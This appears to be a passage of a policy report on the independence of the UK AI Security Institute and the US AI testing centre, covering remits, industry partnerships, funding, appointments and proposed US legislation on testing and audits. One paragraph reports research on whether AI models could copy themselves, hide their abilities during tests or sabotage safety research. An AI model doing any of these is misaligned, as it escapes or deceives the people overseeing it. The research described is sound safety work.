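The renaming removed bias from the institute's remit, but the institute had hardly published on the subject. None of the 25 earlier posts mentions it in a title or summary. Kyle's decision therefore did more to rule out work the institute might have done than to stop work it was regularly publishing.

Other research on social harms continued. In April 2025 the institute announced 20 grants from a programme, opened before the renaming, to make society more resilient to AI. It has since published studies of how chatbots persuade people, whether they misinform voters, and whether they flatter users or admit to being AI when asked. It has also studied fraud and child sexual abuse images, the crimes Kyle wanted it to look at.

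The institute's work on loss of control clearly grew, despite Meyer's early impression that it might be dropping the subject. Its researchers have studied whether models could copy themselves, hide their abilities during tests or sabotage safety research. The institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. By February 2026 it had raised £27 million with its partners and chosen 60 projects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP in March, Narayan (2026) said many experts took seriously the possibility of losing control of advanced AI.

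This leaves a gap for ordinary harms, such as an unfair hiring system. A witness complained in evidence published by UK Parliament that the government had ambitious plans for AI adoption but had taken little action on its risks. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026) counted at least 13 British regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. These regulators may catch some cases of bias, but they lack the institute's early access to models.

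Political caution about being seen to police speech explains why ministers dropped bias from the institute's work better than a wish to promote AI does. Promotion could explain the decision, since companies that sell AI to employers would prefer less attention to bias, but it does not explain why the institute kept studying loss of control, which is at least as bad for the industry's image.

One of the institute's newer subjects, worker productivity, is closer to promotion. In February 2026 it published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity, done alongside the government's Future of Work Unit. Such a study could help companies sell AI, though it could also find only small gains.

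### Agreements, investments and Jade Leung's two jobs

Britain's agreement with Anthropic in February 2025 was the first of several that covered both wider use of AI and research on its security. In July 2025 the government signed an agreement with OpenAI that covered public services, investment in data centres and sharing technical information with the institute. In December it signed one with Google DeepMind on science and public services, and the institute signed its own research memorandum with the company. The institute has since announced partnerships with Microsoft and with ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

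The agreement with Anthropic has led to a government project. In *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services*, DSIT announced in January 2026 that Anthropic would help build an assistant for job seekers, with a pilot later that year. Meta gave $1 million for AI specialists to work on other public services. These contributions make both companies useful to ministers in ways unrelated to testing.

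The government also invests in AI companies. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate in June. In it, a minister described the institute's early access to Anthropic's models and then announced £1.6 billion for Britain's own AI industry, including £500 million for direct investment in British AI firms. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* lists Ineffable Intelligence, a new developer of AI models, among the companies that the state fund has backed. The institute could one day have to test a model from a company that the government has invested in.

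Ministers often present the institute as part of their plans for growth. In January 2026, a minister praised its international work because "boosting public trust in the technology is vital to AI adoption" (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the reply mentioned the institute alongside a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief.

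The closest personal link was Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, whom the prime minister, Keir Starmer, made his AI adviser in August 2025. Markson (2025) reported in *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* that she would split her time between the two jobs. The UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* said she would help Britain "unlock the benefits and prepare for the impacts" of very powerful AI, and linked this to economic growth.

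Leung could take a worrying result straight to the prime minister, which most testers cannot do. But she also helped lead the body that might find fault with a plan she had recommended. There is no evidence that she softened any findings. Transformer still described her as holding both jobs in July 2026, a month before the institute published its most embarrassing report.

Her predecessor as adviser, Matt Clifford, later took a global lobbying job at Anthropic while chairing ARIA, a public body that funds research. Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee to the AI minister. Clifford has since resigned from ARIA. His case does not involve the institute directly, but it shows how easily people move between advising the British government on AI and representing a company whose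 models it tests.

### The move to the Cabinet Office

The institute moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, but it remained close to government work promoting AI. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* announced both the move and an AI Taskforce at the centre of government to pursue "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the taskforce answers to the cabinet secretary and to Narayan, who also has a post in the business department.

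In the Institute for Government article *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop criticised the change for dividing the minister's responsibilities between two departments. It matters more for the institute's independence that the same minister still has an interest in both AI growth and AI testing.

The date of the move also affects what can be concluded from the institute's record. While it was still in DSIT, the institute published the Mythos Preview results and its finding that every system had weak safeguards. It also told The New York Times, for an article in May 2026, that it had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Claude and Gemini. It could therefore publish bad news from inside a growth department, but it published its most awkward disclosures, the August incident report and the Astra finding, after moving to a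 department with somewhat different priorities.

### Money and security work

According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, the institute received £240 million in 2025, enough to last more than three and a half years at its current annual budget. This gives the institute less reason to worry about pleasing ministers before the next budget, although they could still cut its funding.

Its links with the security agencies may also help. Some of its staff came from British intelligence, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, needs accurate warnings about what attackers can do, whether or not those warnings help companies sell AI. These agencies could oppose a minister who wanted a softer assessment. But they also have reasons to keep findings secret,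 so their influence may do more to protect the quality of the tests than the publication of the results.

Henry de Zoete, the permanent director since August 2026, has a different background. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a long-standing government adviser on AI, technology and investment who helped set up the institute and once founded a start-up. His political experience could help him defend the institute, but he lacks the independence of someone from outside government.

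### No law and voluntary access

No statute protects the institute, and ministers have renamed it, changed the subjects it works on and moved it to another department without legislation. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give the institute statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, said in an answer published by UK Parliament that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems.

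Pressure for legislation grew in September 2026. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*, reported that speakers at an event in Parliament wanted licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for the institute. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single AI regulator. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* quotes the committee's concern about the "scale and seriousness" of AI's threats to human rights. A single regulator could cover social harms that the institute no longer studies, but it would not make the institute more independent unless the bill also set out how ministers may direct the institute and who decides what it publishes.

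Narayan promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

Developers control the institute's access to their models, which gives them some influence over what it publishes. The detailed terms of its testing agreements do not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may ask for changes to a report or delay it. Even without those rights, a developer can make testers cautious because it can withhold its next model.

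The US government can do the same. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request to keep new models from British testers came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. An American official said the policy applied to "every new frontier model that comes out". When de Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee, he acknowledged the institute's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 but stressed that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. He described the institute's position as favourably as he reasonably could.

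Parliament has also had trouble questioning the institute. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that his committee had waited almost two months for the institute to confirm a meeting. The institute then offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting. This may have been poor administration, since the request arrived just before the move to the Cabinet Office and a change of director. But because the institute relies on ministers' goodwill instead of a statute, it should be especially careful to answer Parliament.

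### Findings that could hurt a British interest

The institute has published findings that American developers would dislike, but it has not yet faced a clear public test of whether it would publish equally unwelcome findings about a product that the British government owns, uses or hopes to sell abroad.

Google DeepMind is the nearest thing Britain has to a leading national AI developer, although it belongs to an American company. The institute has published prominent reports on particular models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but no title or summary on its blog names a Google model as one it tested, and the blog's headlines mention Google DeepMind only as a partner. The institute has publicly included Gemini among the models with safety gaps, so it has not protected Google completely. Gemini results may also appear in studies of several models. The institute began testing Google's Gemini 4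 Argon in October 2026, so a detailed public report on the model's faults would be informative.

The August incident report harmed a British interest by making the institute look careless, because it said the institute's own tests had led to attacks on members of the public. Burnham wants other countries to use the institute's expertise, and Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that he presents Britain as an "honest broker" on AI. Publishing the incident report was therefore better evidence of independence than another criticism of an American chatbot would be. However, admitting a mistake can help restore a tester's reputation, a benefit not available to a company that loses customers because of an honest report.

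The government's assistant for job seekers would be a harder test. None of the institute's posts up to late October was about an AI system the government had bought or built for the public. If the institute found the assistant unsafe, the finding would embarrass ministers who had promoted it and a company whose next model the institute hoped to test.

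## Ways to protect a tester's findings from promotional pressure

Governments have at least eight ways to protect a tester's findings. Some need only a minister's signature, and others need a new law.

| Arrangement | Pressure it removes | What it costs | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the promotional tasks | Staff no longer have to help and criticise the same companies | Another office has to do the work | The department's growth mission and orders from above |
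| Internal separation | Promotional colleagues cannot direct the testers | Extra managers and less shared knowledge | The head that both teams share |
| Duties fixed in statute | A minister cannot drop a duty by announcement | Slower changes when new risks appear | Dismissals and budget cuts |
| Protected director with a fixed term | The threat of dismissal over a finding | A poor director is harder to remove | Budget cuts and the director's own loyalties |
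| Duty to publish by a deadline | Quiet withholding of finished reports | Attackers may learn something, and companies may share less | Tests that nobody ran |
| Secure funding | The threat of a smaller budget next year | Legislators find it harder to cut wasteful work | Orders and dismissals |
| Move to another department | The old department's growth mission | Disruption, and the new department's own interests | The president's or prime minister's control |
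| Fully independent body | Orders from any department | Money, time and distance from decision-makers | Political appointments and companies' control of access |

Governments probably need to combine these protections, because an independent body with no duty to publish could withhold a report as easily as a department can.

### Deleting or separating the promotional tasks

Howard Lutnick gave the American centre its promotional tasks by announcement, so he could remove them the same way. Other offices already do similar work. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department chose San Francisco for its National AI Center so that staff could work closely with the top AI companies. That office could act as industry's main contact in government, and trade officials could argue against foreign regulation, so the testing centre's staff would never have to defend a model abroad after criticising it.

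If the centre's promotional tasks were deleted, its testers would still work for an agency that promotes AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI consortium and changed the group's scope. NIST was following an AI Action Plan recommendation for work that would "promote the development of AI". Deleting the tasks would not have prevented the June halt to publication either, because the White House officials who ordered the halt did not need those tasks to justify it.

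Splitting the centre into two teams under separate managers would be difficult, because its budget of $10 million a year would leave few people to test anything. The centre isn't currently separate from the officials above it either. Its acting director, Arvind Raman, also leads the Commerce Department office that oversees it, Financial Express notes.

The European Union has tried internal separation in a body with legal powers. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission's digital department, which also works to make European technology more competitive. In May 2024, the Commission announced that the Office would have separate units for regulation and compliance, AI safety, innovation policy, research on AI and robotics, and uses of AI for social good. All the units have the same head. A lead scientific adviser would look after the quality of model evaluations.

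Under the EU's AI Act, the Office can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. The Commission can restrict a model or fine its developer. The Act also provides for a panel of independent experts who can send the Office a formal alert about a dangerous model, so a warning doesn't have to come from the Office's own staff.

The power to fine the developers that the EU AI Office supervises began only in August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the Office's interest in innovation weakens its enforcement. Most of these companies are American, so strict enforcement seldom hurts a European one. The Office's response to a serious fault in a model from Mistral, the leading French developer, would be a better test. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar structure after 1961, and its regulators refused some reactors while its leaders still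 withheld an accident study.

### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, is the bill closest to giving the American centre a legal basis. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would keep the centre in NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

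The duties listed in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) support scrutiny better than Lutnick's list does. The director would have to evaluate systems from both the United States and foreign adversaries, which would make it harder to examine only Chinese models. The amendment omits two of Lutnick's tasks, opposing foreign regulation and securing American dominance of standards, but nothing in the bill forbids a commerce secretary from assigning them again.

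Under the June substitute, the centre would still have one promotional aim, which is to "support activities to ensure" continued American leadership in AI research, development and evaluation. Another version of the bill, probably an earlier one, used the slightly stronger wording "ensure continued leadership" (House Science Committee). Helping America lead in development could conflict with honest testing when the developer's model has a fault, though helping it lead in evaluation is compatible with such testing.

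The publication rules are the bill's main weakness. The director "may" publish an evaluation but is not required to. Information that a company provides would stay secret unless the company agreed to release it. It is unclear whether this rule covers the centre's own test results, but a company could argue that it does when the testers relied on a model and documents the company had supplied. The centre can download an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's help, so the rule would not stop it from publishing its findings on that model. The bill could therefore require the centre to test American models while letting American companies block publication of much of what it finds.

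The bill would also prohibit any level of government from using the information to regulate the company's related activities. Companies would probably share more as a result. But the National Bureau of Standards' tests of AD-X2 protected customers only because the Post Office could act on them. This clause might prevent a regulator from acting similarly on information about an AI model.

The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term and no protection from dismissal. The director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. This would make it harder for the Commerce Department to withhold a warning, but would not help if the White House wanted the warning kept quiet.

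The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the centre's present appropriation. Some lawmakers wanted closer to $100 million, but according to Transformer, a procedural rule bars introduced bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Brian Babin, the Science Committee's chairman, promised to work on raising the figure later. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

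The centre could hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's, which might help it compete with AI companies for staff. But its legal basis would expire after five years, and a director who needed Congress to renew it might hesitate to publish findings that embarrassed a company with many supporters in Congress.

The proposed study of moving the centre is also weaker than it sounds. The commerce secretary "may" carry it out, but need not. It would consider only moving the centre elsewhere within the Commerce Department or to a new agency there, so Congress would learn nothing about moving it to the Energy, War or State departments.

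### Dismissal, publication and money

The White House removed Collin Burns as the centre's director after four days. A fixed term might not protect his successors, because Congress may not be able to give a single director firm protection. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not stop a president from dismissing the head of the consumer finance bureau at will. That official had extensive powers over companies, and judges might treat the head of a tester without such powers differently. Trump has also fired a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, so a seat on a legally independent board doesn't guarantee protection either.

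A protected term would still make dismissal slower and more public, but it would not help if the director agreed with the president or hoped for a job at an AI company afterwards.

A duty to publish depends less on who runs the tester. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House in June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". He pointed out that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide when to share cyber assessments with developers and researchers. But people can also value publication for promotional reasons, and one of Budd's arguments was that the centre's reports helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. His wording would also let officials withhold research by deciding that publication was not possible.

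Congress could write a stricter rule that gives an AI tester a deadline for publishing its findings, much as security researchers often give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. The public report would name the model, the type of flaw and how serious it was, while a classified annex would contain the details an attacker could use. Someone outside the department, such as members of a congressional committee, would need to read the annex so that officials couldn't hide the whole finding in it. Congress opened the reactor safeguards committee's reports to the public by law in 1957, which shows that it can impose such a duty on advisers who have no veto.

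The tester could also publish a list of every model it had tested and the date of each test. The list would reveal little to attackers, but outsiders could use it to see whether the tester was neglecting American models or reporting on only some of them.

Secure funding would have prevented few of the known problems at the American centre. Officials ordered the halt to publication, the dismissal of Burns and the removal of the May announcement. More money would help the centre run more tests, and funding guaranteed for several years would remove one threat that superiors could use. But ministers can still give the British institute new instructions, even though it has multi-year funding.

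### Moving the centre to Energy, War or State

Lawmakers discussed moving the centre out of the Commerce Department but had not written a bill by July. Transformer, which reported on the discussions that month, predicted that the centre wouldn't leave NIST soon. Each of the three departments would bring useful expertise and a conflict of its own.

- **Energy.** Its national laboratories know a great deal about nuclear weapons and can do classified work. But they also develop and use AI, and the department has its supercomputing agreement with AI companies to protect.
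- **War.** Military experts could judge whether a model would really help an enemy. But the department buys AI, and it has had a dispute with Anthropic over the company's models. Its testers might be too kind to a supplier the armed forces depend on, or too harsh to one that had refused their terms. The department also includes the NSA, which might prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that could help it spy on foreign users.
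- **State.** Diplomats could help the centre work with the British institute and its other counterparts. They also represent American interests abroad, so the task of opposing foreign regulation would fit there even more naturally than in the Commerce Department. A bad report on an American model could be awkward just before trade talks.

Moving testing to the Department of Energy or the Department of War would probably remove some of the pressure to help AI companies grow, but it would add secrecy. Security officials have good reasons to keep some findings from attackers, but their organisations also punish staff for revealing too much and rarely for revealing too little. The June order to stop publishing assessments came soon after security officials had gained influence over testing. A move to a security department without a duty to publish might therefore improve the tests but let even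 fewer people read the results.

The Federation of American Scientists article by Mingyan Liu proposes adding an outside check while leaving the testing body's work where it is. The War Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standards behind the classified tests. These centres already have secure facilities, and developers do not fund them. Government agencies would still make the final decision. However, the department sponsors several of these centres, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the government.

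### Private auditors under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Transformer, the draft would move the centre out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and the centre would license private organisations to audit AI developers. Roll Call reports that the draft would authorise $100 million a year for three years, plus any fees from licensing auditors. The centre's authority would then end unless Congress renewed it.

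The draft was later split into separate bills. The part on auditors became the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. Under the bill, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security, appointed by the commerce secretary, would license auditors. The strictest rules apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed auditor and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records.

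The bill would solve both government institutes' access problem, because a company that refused access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. It would also create a conflict of interest, since companies would choose their own auditors, and an auditor known for harsh reports might lose customers. The bill tries to counter this by requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry. An auditor could also lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be dangerous, unless it had warned about the problem. But the bill would protect licensed auditors from most lawsuits over a disaster.

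The bill also brings some promotion into the auditors' standard by requiring a developer to reduce risk enough that a model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk". Counting benefits addresses the complaint about over-caution, but it means auditors must weigh a model's benefits as well as describe its dangers. Two auditors could agree about what a model can do to a power grid and still reach opposite verdicts because one expects greater economic benefits from it.

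If an auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend the model. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need their agreement. The power to stop a leading American model would therefore belong to the head of a department whose mission is to promote economic growth. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for private auditors, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent.

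None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those bills had reached the House floor, and that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. The FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee. In November, Trahan published a summary of changes that would let stronger state laws survive, but the full revised text had not appeared by the end of the month (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In February, a bipartisan group of senators had introduced its own bill to establish the centre in law (MeriTalk).

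All these bills will lapse if they don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects Maria Cantwell, one of the senators behind the February bill, to chair the Senate's commerce committee. She wants NIST to write enforceable safety standards and wants independent auditors to check models before release. But most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto them.

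None of the bills discussed here would put testing in a fully independent body. Such a body could publish without a department's permission, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can. But it would need its own offices, computers, secure facilities and lawyers, which would be expensive for an organisation the size of the American centre. Its staff might also hear less about what agencies need to know.

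### A serious flaw a week before launch

Suppose government testers find that a leading American model will help almost anyone break into hospital networks. The company plans to release it in seven days, but a reliable fix would take six weeks.

Today, the centre would tell the company about the flaw under their voluntary agreement. Other agencies might also know, because NIST says evaluators from across government may take part in the tests. Raman would know, and so would, probably, the White House officials to whom the centre's staff now informally report. If the finding came from the classified process under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director would control whether researchers heard about it.

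Raman, Lutnick or the White House could each keep the finding from the public without having to give a reason. The government might restrict the model, as it did Mythos, but no official would have to decide anything or answer the testers. The company could release the model on schedule, and hospitals could first learn about the flaw from an attack.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would change this only slightly. The centre's director could take the warning directly to the National Security Council, but publication would remain optional. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems, but it would probably not help either. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers incidents outside structured testing, in systems that companies already offer to others.

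Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a private auditor would probably be the one to find the flaw. If the finding overturned the auditor's earlier approval of the company's safeguards, the auditor would have seven days to report to the company and the under secretary at the same time. The company would then have seven days to say what it planned to do, and the auditor another seven to judge the plan. The company would have to send the plan and the auditor's judgment to the under secretary within 21 days of receiving the report.

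If everyone used all the time allowed, the report would arrive on the day of the launch and the final documents three weeks later. But an auditor who thought the flaw posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, leaving at least four days to stop the launch. The bill defines such a risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

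The company would have to answer in writing, and state attorneys general could sign up to receive the report, so the Commerce Department could not keep it to itself. The public might still have to wait, because the bill requires companies to publish their auditors' regular reports within 30 days, with redactions, but not these urgent ones. The company would have to publish its own assessment of catastrophic risks at launch and could not knowingly mislead readers about it.

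Suppose Congress had created an independent tester with protected members and a duty to publish. The tester would immediately tell the company and the security agencies what it had found. If the company launched the model anyway, the tester would issue a short notice that day, naming the model and warning hospitals about the danger without explaining how to carry out the attack. A congressional committee would receive the details in a classified annex. The commerce secretary would have 60 days to reply publicly to the tester's recommendations, like the deadline senators wanted for replies to the NTSB.

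No department could suppress this notice, and a president who fired the members over it would draw attention to the finding. Without enforcement power, the tester could not delay the launch, so attackers could get the model even though hospitals had been warned. The company might also refuse to submit its next model. An independent tester would therefore need a legal right of access like the one the FRONTIER Act would give private auditors.
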